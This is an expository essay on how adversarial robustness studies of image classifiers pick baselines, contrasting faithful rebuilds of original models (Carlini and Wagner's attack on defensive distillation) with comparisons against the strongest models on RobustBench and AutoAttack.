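# Reproducing earlier models or using the strongest ones: how adversarial robustness research chooses its baselines

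## What a robustness comparison measures and what can distort it

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep giving correct answers when someone slightly alters its inputs to make it fail. Most of the research discussed here concerns image classifiers. Some of it proposes attacks, which are procedures for finding harmful alterations, and some proposes defences, which are ways of building or training a model so that attacks fail. Both kinds of research require choosing models to experiment on. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) deliberately chose to test new attacks on a network that classified 80% of ordinary test images correctly, although they knew that the best networks at the time managed 95%.

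A researcher can compare new work with earlier work in several ways. An original-model comparison tests on a faithful copy of the model from the earlier work. A best-model comparison uses the strongest published result, whatever produced it. A common-settings comparison retrains every method with one architecture, one data set and controlled training settings. In each case, the earlier method or model is the baseline. If its figure is taken from its paper without a new measurement, that figure is a quoted number.

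### Accuracy with and without an attacker

Robustness comparisons usually use CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 colour images, each 32 pixels square, in ten classes such as airplane, cat, frog and truck (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). Researchers train on 50,000 of the images and test on the other 10,000, so one percentage point of accuracy is 100 test images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collected figures for 186 robust models, of which 118 are CIFAR-10 models.

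Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that a model classifies correctly. An adversarial example is an input deliberately changed slightly so that the model gets it wrong. A threat model is the stated set of limits on the attacker, including how large the change may be. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Carlini, Athalye and colleagues divide these limits into goals (any wrong answer, or one particular wrong answer), knowledge (usually everything, including the network's weights) and capabilities. For images, the capability is normally a maximum distance, ε, between the original and the altered picture. The most common distance, ℓ∞, is the largest change to any single colour value. The convention on CIFAR-10 is ε = 8/255, which means each value, on its scale from 0 to 255, may change by at most 8. Carlini and colleagues point out that without a threat model,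 a claim of robustness is either impossible or trivially easy to refute.

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) defines robust accuracy as the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly under every allowed change. Nobody can compute this exactly for a network of useful size, so the robust accuracy that researchers report is the share of test inputs still classified correctly under a stated attack. (Robust error is 100% minus this.) The reported figure is an upper bound on the true value, because a better attack may cause the model to misclassify inputs it got right under the first. Certified accuracy, the share of test inputs for which a proof shows that no allowed change alters the correct answer, is a lower bound. It is often far below the true value because the proofs are conservative.

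### Attacks, and training against them

The workhorse among attacks is projected gradient descent, or PGD. In the form used by Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, it starts from a random point close to the image x and repeats one update:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^{t} + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

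L is the loss, which grows as the network with weights θ does worse on the correct label y. Its gradient shows which way to change each colour value in the picture to raise the loss. The sign function keeps the gradient's direction for each value and discards its size, α sets the length of the step, and the projection Π moves any value outside the allowed changes S back to the limit.

Adversarial training, which means training a model on adversarial examples made along the way, puts this attack inside the training loop. Mądry and colleagues wrote the aim as a min-max problem:

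$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

The attacker finds the allowed change δ that hurts most (the inner maximum), and the defender chooses weights that keep the average of those worst cases low (the outer minimum). In practice, PGD-AT does this by running PGD on each batch of images and then updating the weights on the altered images instead of the originals. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019) proposed a variant called TRADES in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. Its loss has one term for errors on clean images and another for the gap between the network's outputs on a clean image and on its altered copy. Raising the weight on the second term from 1 to 6 lowered their CIFAR-10 network's clean accuracy from 88.64% to 84.92% and raised its robust accuracy from 49.14% to 56.61%.

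Mądry and colleagues tested PGD by restarting it from 100,000 random points around single images. The final losses were close together, which suggested that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. But they ran this test on their own networks, and PGD can fail badly on other people's defences. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, attributed such failures to PGD's fixed step size and its usual loss function, cross-entropy. When a network assigns almost all the probability to one class, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and PGD stops moving. Multiplying a network's output scores by a large constant is enough to cause this. The network's measured robust accuracy then rises, even though its decisions are unchanged and it is no more robust.

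Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks with nothing to tune, which has become the standard test of robust accuracy. Two of the attacks are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one using cross-entropy and the other a loss that is unaffected by rescaling the model's outputs. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest change to an image that alters the model's prediction. The fourth, Square Attack, queries the model and doesn't use gradients. Each attack runs only on the images that the model still classifies correctly after the earlier attacks. Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack to more than 50 published models. Robust accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported in all but two cases, and for 13 models it was lower by more than 10%.

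### How wide residual networks became the usual choice

An architecture is the layout of a network's layers, as distinct from how the network is trained. In a residual network, each block of layers computes a correction and adds it to the block's input, which makes very deep networks trainable. By 2016 some had over a thousand layers. *Wide Residual Networks* (Zagoruyko and Komodakis, 2016) instead made the layers wider, multiplying the number of features each one computes. In the paper's notation, WRN-28-10 has 28 convolutional layers and ten times the usual width. It beat a thin 1,001-layer network by 0.92 percentage points on CIFAR-10. WRN-40-4 trained eight times faster than the thin network, with roughly as many weights.

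The reason to use wide networks for robustness, and not only for clean accuracy, came from Mądry and colleagues, who found that small networks trained against PGD could end up putting every image in the same class. They argued that a robust classifier has to keep a whole small box around each image on the correct side of its decision boundary, which takes a more complicated boundary than separating single points. So for CIFAR-10 they widened a residual network tenfold. With ordinary training it reached 95.2% clean accuracy. With PGD-AT it reached 87.3% clean accuracy, and 45.8% robust accuracy under 20 steps of PGD.

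Zhang and colleagues then adopted the "same neural network architecture", WRN-34-10, for TRADES. By 2020, according to Croce and colleagues, it was common practice to try new attacks on the public models from these two papers. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) set out to beat the record in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They knew that a modified architecture held it, but they chose ordinary wide residual networks because these were widely used for the problem. The most robust of the 98 CIFAR-10 models that Bunzel lists for ε = 8/255 is also a wide residual network, WRN-94-16, with 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust accuracy. Wide networks are popular partly because they perform well and partly out of habit, though the habit does make results easier to compare.

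### What a reported gain is made of

A measured robust accuracy depends on at least six things, and it helps to write them out:

**R(method, architecture, training settings, data, attack, random seed)**

Training settings include the learning rate, weight decay, number of epochs (passes through the training data), stopping rule, and everything else fixed before training except the method, architecture and data. Data includes any images beyond the standard 50,000. The attack term covers both the threat model and the attack procedure. The seed determines the random starting weights and the order of the images.

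Any of the last five can change R while the method stays the same. When the attack changed, the network that Mądry and colleagues trained went from 56.1% against a single gradient step to 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty. Bartoldson and colleagues mention a case in which a change of architecture was enough to raise the CIFAR-10 record from 70.69% to 71.07%. Training settings can matter much more. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) ran PGD-AT once and measured a robust error of 43.2% at the best point and 51.4% at the end, so the choice of stopping point alone made a difference of 8.2 points. Data matters too, and Croce and colleagues flag every model on their list that used extra images because these give "a clear advantage for both clean and robust accuracy".

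The effect of the random seed depends on the method. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) trained more than twenty methods three times each, with different seeds. PGD-AT averaged 44.33% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, with a standard deviation of 0.08. FGSM-RS, which takes one gradient step where PGD takes several, averaged 43.09% with a standard deviation of 5.33, and a method called ELLE averaged 32.46% with a standard deviation of 25.27. One-step training can suddenly collapse to almost no robustness. ELLE's spread is about what one collapsed run in three would produce, so a single run could have made it look either competitive or useless.

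A reported gain is a difference between two values of R. It belongs to the method only if the other five terms match (for the seed, matching means averaging over several runs of each method). Suppose an old paper reports method A on architecture a with settings s, a new paper reports method B on architecture a′ with settings s′, and the remaining terms agree. Then

$$R(B,a',s') - R(A,a,s) = \left[R(B,a',s') - R(A,a',s')\right] + \left[R(A,a',s') - R(A,a,s)\right]$$

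The left bracket is what the new method adds under the new conditions, and the right bracket is what the old method would have gained from those conditions alone. Subtracting one published number from the other gives only the sum of the two. Separating them requires training the old method under the new conditions and measuring R(A, a′, s′), which neither paper contains. Until someone does this, the differences in architecture and settings are confounders, meaning differences between the experiments, other than the method, that could explain the gap in results.

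In the TRADES paper, Zhang and colleagues report 56.61% accuracy under attack for TRADES and 47.04% for the network of Mądry and colleagues, a gain of 9.6 points. The two results share the same architecture, data set, 20-step PGD attack and allowed change to the input. This is a closer match than in many comparisons, including some in the same table that use quoted numbers from other attacks and, in one case, an allowed change half as large. Training settings could still affect the gap, since Rice and colleagues gained 8.2 points, nearly as much, by changing when training stopped. Even nominally matched networks can differ. When Zhang and colleagues trained their own version of the Mądry network for a different test, its clean accuracy was 85.49%, compared with 87.30% for the published one.

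The same arithmetic applies to the clean accuracy that robust models lose, which Bunzel measured for CIFAR-10 models at ε = 8/255. The average loss is 12.0 points against the best ordinary model, 7.6 against an ordinary model of the same or a similar architecture, and 7.9 when only exact architecture matches are counted. More than a third of the apparent loss came from comparing different architectures.

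### Three questions

Carlini and colleagues observe that a study's motive should shape its method. In a comparison, the motive determines which terms of R should stay fixed. Researchers ask at least three different questions, and each may require a different baseline.

A test of whether a published defence works as claimed leaves only the attack open, because the original paper has already fixed the method, architecture, settings and data. The claim is about one value of R and involves no second method. The attacker must also respect the threat model that the defenders stated. Carlini and colleagues note that if the defenders claimed robustness to ℓ2 changes (ordinary straight-line distance) of up to 1.5, an adversarial example under some other measure of distance may be well worth publishing, but it does not break the defence.

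Whether method A is better than method B is a question about a difference, so everything in the previous part of this section applies to it. It also has no single answer if A does better on one architecture and B does better on another.

One use of a robustness comparison is to find the highest R anyone can now achieve under a fixed attack, with method, architecture, settings and data all free to vary. Bartoldson and colleagues trained on 300 million synthetic images and reached 74% under AutoAttack, three points above the previous record. For this use, it does not matter which of their choices produced the gain. From many smaller runs, they also fitted curves relating robustness to the size of the model and the amount and quality of the data, and the curves level off near 90%. Part of that ceiling comes from the test itself. In a small trial, people also disagreed with the official label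 on about a tenth of the attacked images, because the attack had changed what the picture appeared to show.

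## The case for rebuilding the original model

Carlini and Wagner deliberately copied the 80% network they attacked from *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015), which proposed a defence called defensive distillation. The defence cut an attack's success rate from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10, and from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST, a set of 70,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits. Carlini and Wagner set out to show that these gains were illusory, using the network that had produced them.

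### How defensive distillation works

Distillation began as a way to compress networks. A large network labels the training images, and a small one learns from those labels. Papernot and colleagues wanted robustness instead, so they kept both networks the same size.

The procedure depends on the softmax, the last layer of a classifier, which converts the network's raw scores z (called logits) into probabilities. Papernot and colleagues divide the logits by a constant T, the temperature:

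$$F_i(x) = \frac{e^{z_i(x)/T}}{\sum_l e^{z_l(x)/T}}$$

A high temperature flattens the probabilities. The top class received an average probability of 0.72 from their CIFAR-10 network at T = 1 and 0.11 at T = 40, where an even split among ten classes would give 0.10. Training then goes as follows:

1. Train a network on the ordinary labels at a high temperature, such as T = 100.
2. Run every training image through this network and record the full set of probabilities. An untidy 7 might get 0.6 for "7" and 0.4 for "1".
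3. Train a second network with the same architecture on the same images at the same temperature, using the recorded probabilities as labels.
4. Set T back to 1 and classify new images with the second network.

Papernot and colleagues argued that the softer labels keep the second network from fitting its training images too tightly, which should make its answers more stable around each image. They tested this with a single attack, JSMA, which picks out the most influential input values and pushes each one to a fixed extreme. They took 100 test images from each data set, tried to get each one misclassified as each of the nine other classes, and gave up on a target class once the attack changed more than 112 values. They conceded that distillation "could still be vulnerable to other attacks", but thought it unclear how an attacker could exploit knowledge of the defence.

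### The copy

The CIFAR-10 network has nine layers: two convolutional layers with 64 filters each, a pooling layer, two convolutional layers with 128 filters, another pooling layer, two fully connected layers of 256 units, and the softmax. The MNIST network has the same layout with fewer filters and units. Papernot and colleagues reported 80.95% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and called it "comparable to state-of-the-art performance for unaugmented datasets". (Augmentation means adding altered copies of the training images, such as shifted or mirrored ones.)

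Carlini and Wagner trained the same layers as Papernot and colleagues and got 80% accuracy. In a footnote they explained why they had not used a network with 95% accuracy: for the most accurate comparison, "we feel it is important to reproduce their model architectures". They could see that the network was heavily overfitted. It classified 98% of its training images correctly but only 80% of the validation images, and its loss was 0.05 on the first set and 1.2 on the second. Augmentation or more dropout, which switches off random units during training, might have reduced the overfitting, but Carlini and Wagner added neither because Papernot and colleagues hadn't.

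The two papers' published settings match for CIFAR-10 but differ in one respect for MNIST. The March 2016 text of the distillation paper lists a momentum of 0.5 (momentum controls how much of each weight update carries over into the next), while Carlini and Wagner list 0.9 under a caption describing the parameters as identical. One of the figures may be a misprint. Carlini and Wagner may also have worked from the conference version, which they cite, or from information given by Papernot, whom they thank for discussing their implementation. The effect on clean accuracy was negligible, at 99.5% for the copy and 99.51% for the original.

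The distillation paper gives two different decay factors for the CIFAR-10 learning rate. Every ten epochs, the rate is multiplied by 0.5 according to the table, but by 0.95 according to the text. After 50 epochs, the rate is about 0.0006 with the first factor and about 0.008 with the second, thirteen times higher. Carlini and Wagner followed the table. Anyone who rebuilds a model from its written description has to make choices like this.

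### How the defence broke

During training at T = 100, the softmax divides the logits by 100, so the network learns logits about 100 times larger. When T is reset to 1 for testing, the logits stay large but are no longer divided. Carlini and Wagner measured the total size of the logits at 5.8 on average in the ordinary network and 482 in the distilled one. With logits this large, the gradient of the softmax output rounds to zero, the same failure that Croce and Hein later described in PGD. Papernot and colleagues had seen the gradients shrink by factors of up to 10³⁰ and taken this as a sign of a smoother model.

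Carlini and Wagner's attacks work on the logits directly. To push an image x towards a chosen wrong class t, the ℓ2 version looks for the change δ that minimises

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot \max\left(\max_{i \neq t} Z(x+\delta)_i - Z(x+\delta)_t,\; -\kappa\right)$$

Z stands for the logits. The first term keeps the change small. With κ = 0, the second term reaches zero as soon as class t has the highest logit. The attack avoids the softmax and its rounding to zero, and it searches for a c that compensates for the logits' inflated scale.

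The attacks succeeded on 100% of images, with and without distillation. That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because Carlini and Wagner counted a success however large the change was. The 2019 guidelines by Carlini and colleagues, with Papernot among the co-authors, point out that an attack without a size limit should always reach 100% and that the size of the change is what researchers should report. Carlini and Wagner did report it. These are their averages for a randomly chosen target class, with colour values on a scale from 0 to 1:

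| Measure of change | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 (pixels changed) | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| ℓ2 (straight-line distance) | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| ℓ∞ (largest single change) | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation added almost no value. That is a little harsh for CIFAR-10, where the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ distances both rose by about 80%, but the resulting ℓ∞ distance of 0.023 is still below the 8/255 (about 0.031) that later became the usual allowance. The original claim holds up even less well under Papernot and colleagues' own limit, which let the attacker change 112 values. Against the hardest of the nine target classes, the ℓ0 attack needed to change an average of 29 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image, which is at most 87 colour values, and 36 pixels in an MNIST image.

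Having a copy of the defence also let Carlini and Wagner reproduce its apparent success and then make it disappear by changing only the attack. They trained networks at temperatures from 1 to 100 and ran the old attack, JSMA, on them. Its success rate fell rapidly as the temperature rose, as Papernot and colleagues had found. When Carlini and Wagner switched to their own ℓ2 attack on MNIST, temperature had no effect on the distance needed to fool the network (the correlation was −0.05).

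### Why the substitute matters

If Carlini and Wagner had instead distilled a modern network with 95% accuracy and broken that, the new architecture and training settings would have been confounders. Papernot and colleagues could have replied that their defence worked on their own network and that something in the new one had made it fail.

If Carlini and Wagner had added augmentation and extra dropout to the original network, defenders of distillation could reasonably have objected to the test. Their theory was that distillation helps by reducing overfitting, which augmentation and dropout also do. Distillation would then have had less to fix, and its failure would have been weak evidence about the overfitted network on which it had seemed to work. By leaving the overfitting alone, Carlini and Wagner tested the defence where its theory predicted it would help most. Rebuilding the original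 model also kept them from picking a network that happened to suit their attack.

Papernot and colleagues presented distillation as a defence for deep classifiers generally, not just for one nine-layer network, so a single counterexample on any network is enough to refute their claim. But its defenders could still fall back on a narrower one. The narrowest claim worth making is that the defence worked in the original experiments, and an attack on the original model refutes that too.

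The argument applies mainly to refutation. Carlini and Wagner also wanted other researchers to adopt their attacks as a standard test for new defences, and that purpose gives no particular reason to use the 80% network. Success on it is weak evidence about how the attacks will perform on better networks.

### What low clean accuracy does to the figures

Robust accuracy can never be higher than clean accuracy. Making no change at all is one of the attacker's options, so an image that the network already gets wrong counts as a failure before the attack begins. If C is the clean accuracy and an attack fools a share s of the images that the network classifies correctly, then

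$$\text{robust accuracy} = C\,(1 - s)$$

Misclassified images similarly distort average distances. For their "best case" measure, Carlini and Wagner try all nine wrong classes and keep the one that needs the smallest change. If an image is misclassified, one of those classes is already the network's answer, so the smallest change is zero. They note that a classifier with 80% accuracy will therefore produce a zero in 20% of cases. If correctly classified images need an average change of d, the reported mean is C × d, where C is the classifier's accuracy.

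Take two networks that are equally hard to fool on the images they get right. An attack succeeds on 40% of those images, and the average smallest change is 0.20. On 1,000 test images, the results would be:

| | 80% network | 95% network |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before the attack | 800 | 950 |
| Correct after the attack | 480 | 570 |
| Robust accuracy | 48% | 57% |
| Robust accuracy as a share of clean accuracy | 60% | 60% |
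| Mean smallest change, with errors counted as zero | 0.16 | 0.19 |

The second network looks nine points more robust, but only because its ordinary accuracy is higher. A researcher who compared a new defence on the 95% network with an old one on the 80% network could report the gap as progress in robustness.

The other ways of choosing a target are less affected. When the target is a random wrong class, a misclassified image needs no change only if the target matches the network's mistake, which happens one time in nine. This applies to 2.2% of all images at 80% accuracy and 0.6% at 95%. When the target is the hardest class, no image gets a zero, because the hardest class is never the one the network has already chosen.

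The problem also mostly cancels out when both networks have the same clean accuracy. Papernot and colleagues measured 80.95% without distillation and 81.39% with it at T = 20. In Carlini and Wagner's best case, the average ℓ2 change on CIFAR-10 was 0.17 for the ordinary network and 0.36 for the distilled one. If a fifth of the images contributed zeros to each average, the averages for the remaining images would be about 0.21 and 0.45, with the same ratio. The low accuracy therefore had little effect on Carlini and Wagner's comparison. It matters more when a reader compares one of their distances with a figure from a more accurate network.

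On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Carlini and Wagner attacked only images that the network had classified correctly, because a misclassified image can count as adversarial without any change. Carlini and colleagues mention that papers differ on whether to require this. In some, an altered image counts as adversarial whenever the network labels it differently from the original, even if the original label was wrong, so a misclassified image must be changed too. Under the guidelines, researchers should report clean accuracy in every case.

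### Whether a weak network is too easy a target

A network that gets a fifth of ordinary images wrong may have decision boundaries close to many of the images it gets right. If so, an attack could seem strong against it but work poorly against a better network. Adjusting the figures can account for the limit that errors on ordinary images place on robust accuracy, but it can't correct for this possible weakness in the network itself.

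Carlini and Wagner also ran their three attacks on Inception v3, a pre-trained ImageNet network whose top five guesses include the correct label 96% of the time. Each attack reached its target class on all 1,000 images. For a random target, the average ℓ∞ change was 0.006, about one and a half steps on the 0-to-255 colour scale. This is smaller than the 0.013 needed on the CIFAR-10 network, but Carlini and Wagner warn against comparing distances directly across models, since an ImageNet picture has many more pixels over which to spread a change.

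The older attacks, by contrast, did worse on ImageNet than on the small CIFAR-10 network. The fast gradient sign method, which takes one step in the direction of the gradient's sign, reached a random target on 51% of CIFAR-10 images but only 2% of ImageNet images. JSMA needed so much computation on ImageNet that Carlini and Wagner could not run it and recorded it as always failing. A comparison on CIFAR-10 alone would therefore have understated the advantage of the new attacks.

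The Inception network had no defence, so the test shows that the attacks work on a strong ordinary network but leaves open how a strong distilled network would have fared. A better CIFAR-10 network is unlikely to have rescued the defence, for two reasons. Distillation also failed on MNIST, where the network had 99.5% clean accuracy. It failed because its use of temperature inflates the logits, which would happen in a good network as well as a poor one. It remains unclear how much the distances would have changed, because that depends on how well results carry over between architectures.

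### From copies to standard models

In *Reflecting on "Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks"* (2022), Carlini reviews the paper's strengths and mistakes. The strengths include a thorough comparison with earlier attacks, which new papers often skipped at the time. The mistakes include two wrong equations, which he has left uncorrected because he sees a paper as a record of its time, and an attack with too many components. He does not list the choice of an 80% network as a strength or a mistake.

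By 2018, though, Carlini and Wagner had changed their approach. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from a single year's International Conference on Learning Representations. Seven of them owed their apparent robustness to gradients that were missing, random or otherwise useless to an attacker. The paper's new attacks broke six of these completely and one partially. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used what they call "standard models", which were a wide residual network trained to 95% clean accuracy for CIFAR-10 and Inception v3 for ImageNet. They kept the data set and the threat model from each defence's paper.

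When Athalye and colleagues tested a defence on a different network from the original, they sometimes reproduced the published result first, which meant the defenders could not say that their method had never worked on the new network. One such defence, thermometer encoding, replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros, with more ones for higher values. Its claimed robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 80%. Athalye and colleagues got the same 80% with the defenders' own attack and then cut it to 30% with theirs. Another defence alters images before classifying them, for example by rebuilding them from patches of clean pictures. It was originally tested on the network ResNet-50. Athalye and colleagues reproduced the results on Inception v3 and then reduced accuracy to zero.

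Athalye and colleagues were more open to objection when they attacked PixelDefend, which uses an image-generating model to clean up each picture before classification. They replaced that model, PixelCNN, with a relative called PixelCNN++ because a trained copy was available. They reduced accuracy to 9%, against a claimed 46%, but they do not report reproducing the 46% first. PixelDefend's creators could have attributed the drop to the replacement, though that objection seems unlikely to succeed given the size of the drop.

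Athalye and colleagues mention obtaining only one trained component from a defence's developers, a detector that flags adversarial images by how far they lie from their neighbours. They also trained a second version of that detector themselves. They released their own re-implementations of all nine defences, and often had little choice, since only four had complete source code available. According to Carlini and colleagues, the re-implementation took five times as long as the security evaluation. Faithful reproduction took little work in 2016, when there was one small network to copy, but with nine defences and missing code it became the largest part of the project.

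### Testing the original itself

Researchers don't need to rebuild a model when the defenders release their trained network. Carlini and colleagues ask defenders to release the same model that the paper evaluated, because comparisons with the paper may not be exact otherwise.

Testing original models was much easier two years after the study by Athalye and colleagues. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen recent defences, having obtained the source code for every one from public releases or on request. They mainly wanted to find out whether each defence had originally been evaluated adequately. They explicitly do not claim that the underlying techniques have no merit, since another version of the same idea might still improve robustness. A test on an original model can establish little more than that the defence's original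 evaluation was inadequate, which is a narrower conclusion than "distillation does not work".

One of the thirteen defences combines several small networks and trains them to disagree in their second choices. Its reported robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 48.4%, with changes of up to 0.01 per colour value. Tramèr and colleagues started from the original code and trained weights. Tripling the attack's step size lowered accuracy to 26%, raising the number of steps to 250 lowered it to 10%, and making three attempts per image lowered it to 7%. A different type of attack, repeated several times on the images still classified correctly, lowered it to zero. The weights were the same throughout, so the changes to the attack caused the entire drop. Carlini and Wagner, working with a copy, could only approximate this comparison.

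Tramèr and colleagues wrote to the teams behind all thirteen defences before submitting their paper. All but one team replied, and all who replied accepted that the attacks worked. Such agreement is easier to get when nobody can dispute which model was attacked.

### Keeping the model but not its score

A faithful reproduction of an earlier model can still report a lower accuracy than the original paper claimed. Carlini and colleagues say that if a paper claimed 99% accuracy for a defence and a later attack reduced it to 80%, researchers should compare new work with 80%, because "the original result is wrong". They also ask researchers to check that nobody has broken the earlier defence and to explain any results that contradict earlier ones.

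The error can also go in the other direction. In *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses* (2018), an advice page that the 2019 guidelines replaced, Carlini describes a new defence that scores 90% against a fixed set of existing attacks and an old one that scores 10% against attacks designed to break it. He writes that calling the new one 80 points better is like declaring a simple network on MNIST superior to a residual network on CIFAR-10 because 99% is more than 95%. He thought this kind of comparison was the most common in the literature at the time.

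Following the guidelines can reintroduce the substitute model. For thermometer encoding, the figure to use after 2018 is 30% instead of 80%. But the 80% was first measured on the defenders' network, and the 30% comes from the network that Athalye and colleagues trained, so an author who corrects the score also changes the model, perhaps without noticing.

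## The case for comparing with the strongest current model

The corrected score of 30% for thermometer encoding is accurate but easy to beat. Mądry and colleagues had already reported 45.8% for PGD-AT, the standard method, so a new defence could score well above 30% and still do worse than PGD-AT.

Supporters of best-model comparisons worry that a gain over a weak baseline may disappear against a strong one. For example, on RobustBench, a public ranking of robust image classifiers, the 2017 PGD-AT network of Mądry and colleagues scores 44.04% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, while the TRADES network of Zhang and colleagues scores 53.08%, nine points higher. But Rice and colleagues reached 53.42% with PGD-AT by choosing a better stopping point and using a network twice as wide. Anyone who compared TRADES only with the 2017 network would credit its loss function with a gain that PGD-AT could also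 achieve.

People who need a robust classifier also have little use for an improved version of a poor one. If a method raised the 2017 network from 44% to 49%, the improved network would rank behind 76 other models in the April 2026 table. However, Croce and colleagues, who run the ranking, acknowledge that a good score does not guarantee safety in real use, because real attackers are not limited to small changes in colour values.

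The remaining argument is that researchers who choose their own baseline can choose one that is easy to beat. Attack research has a similar problem because researchers habitually test attacks on the same two public models. When Croce and colleagues described the ranking, the best three attacks on the CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues were within 0.07 points of one another. A gap that small is little evidence of which attack is better, and after so many tests some attacks may have been fitted to those two models.

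### How the ranking works

The ranking grew out of the re-test in which Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on models from 35 papers and found nearly all the reported figures too high. Some of the overestimates came from papers that had tried to follow the guidelines of Carlini and colleagues. Croce and Hein concluded that guidelines were not enough and that the field needed a test with no settings to adjust. They proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences.

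AutoAttack's versions of PGD start with a step of 2ε and check their progress at fixed points. If fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, the attack halves the step and restarts from the best image so far. The loss that ignores rescaling is a ratio of gaps between logits. For an image that the network still classifies correctly, it is

$$\text{loss} = -\frac{a - b}{a - c}$$

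Here a is the logit of the correct class, which is the largest, and b and c are the second-largest and third-largest logits. Multiplying every logit by 100 multiplies both gaps by 100 and leaves the ratio unchanged, so the inflated logits of defensive distillation would not affect it.

Croce and colleagues admit only classifiers that such a test can handle:

- The gradients must not be zero in general. Thermometer encoding would fail here, because turning colour values into ones and zeros leaves no slope to follow.
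- The classifier must give the same answer every time it sees the same image.
- It must not solve an optimisation problem for each image as part of classifying it, since an attacker would then have to compute gradients through the whole process.

Defences that break these rules often make standard attacks fail without becoming much more robust. A recent example, in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026), is a classifier that adds random noise to an image and reads features from an image-generating model. Its robust accuracy fell substantially when the attack averaged over the randomness. Still, the rules mean that "the strongest current model" is the strongest of one family. Huang and colleagues note that every competitive model in the ranking relies on adversarial training. Croce and colleagues accept that the rules may bias the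 ranking and say they will relax them once a reliable standard test exists for the excluded kinds of defence.

To enter, a team must have a public paper and share its trained weights with the maintainers, who run AutoAttack themselves. The maintainers may temporarily list a model without weights, but they mark its score as unverified.

AutoAttack also includes a check for misleading gradients. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, runs last and should find little that the gradient attacks missed. If it lowers robust accuracy by more than another 0.2%, the gradients are probably misleading and the software prints a warning. Croce and colleagues added this check because of k-Winners-Take-All, a defence that keeps only the largest values in each layer. Its paper reported 52.4% robust accuracy. AutoAttack lowered this to 18.50%, with Square Attack responsible for more than ten points of the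 drop. Running Square Attack 30 times instead of once lowered it to 7.40%.

RobustBench lists the results of such extra attacks in a separate column, which gives the lowest robust accuracy anyone has reported for that exact model. Another group used an adaptive attack, designed for a particular defence, to reduce the robust accuracy of a different network with the same k-Winners-Take-All defence to 0.16%. RobustBench mentions this result in a note but keeps the listed model's score at 7.40%, because the two networks have different weights.

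The maintainers also run a "model zoo", a library of trained networks that anyone can load with two lines of code. It held more than 80 models by 2021. Researchers who study attacks can download strong models instead of training them, which removes most of the work of using them.

### The top of the CIFAR-10 table

In April 2026, the WRN-94-16 of Bartoldson and colleagues ranked first in the table at ε = 8/255. It reached 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy after training with 300 million extra synthetic images. Its paper dates from 2024, and no model in the table came from a later conference or journal. Either progress had slowed or fewer teams were submitting. In February 2026, Huang and colleagues still treated the same basic recipe as the state of the art.

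The table below gives the first five places and two lower ones, with the order that AutoAttack alone would produce.

| Rank | Model | AutoAttack | Best known attack | Rank by AutoAttack alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | WRN-94-16 | 73.71% | 73.71% | 2 |
| 2 | WRN-94-16 with MeanSparse | 75.28% | 73.10% | 1 |
| 3 | WRN-82-8 | 71.59% | 71.59% | 4 |
| 4 | Modified WRN-70-16 | 71.07% | 71.07% | 6 |
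| 5 | WRN-70-16 | 70.69% | 70.69% | 7 |
| 7 | Modified WRN-70-16 with MeanSparse | 72.08% | 68.94% | 3 |
| 16 | WRN-70-16 with a neural ODE block | 71.28% | 64.20% | 5 |

The second model adds an operator to the first. *MeanSparse* (2024) describes this operator, which researchers insert before a network's activation functions after training. For each channel of features, they measure the mean μ and standard deviation σ over the training set. The operator then replaces any value within ασ of the mean with the mean itself, where α is a single setting for the whole network. This is meant to block small changes that an attacker could exploit while letting larger, more informative ones through.

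This experiment is unusually well controlled because the weights, architecture, data and seed are the same with and without the operator. Adding the operator raises accuracy under AutoAttack by 1.57 points. By the reasoning of the first section, the gain should be due to the method.

But a flattened stretch has zero gradient, and AutoAttack relies partly on gradients. The lower figure comes from running its two versions of PGD with a standard remedy, which keeps the real operator for computing the network's output but substitutes a smooth one for computing gradients. That puts the model 0.61 points below the network it was meant to improve. The modified WRN-70-16 falls 2.13 points below its own original. Without this remedy, using the same attack on both models in each pair distorted the comparison, because the attack worked less well on the modified one.

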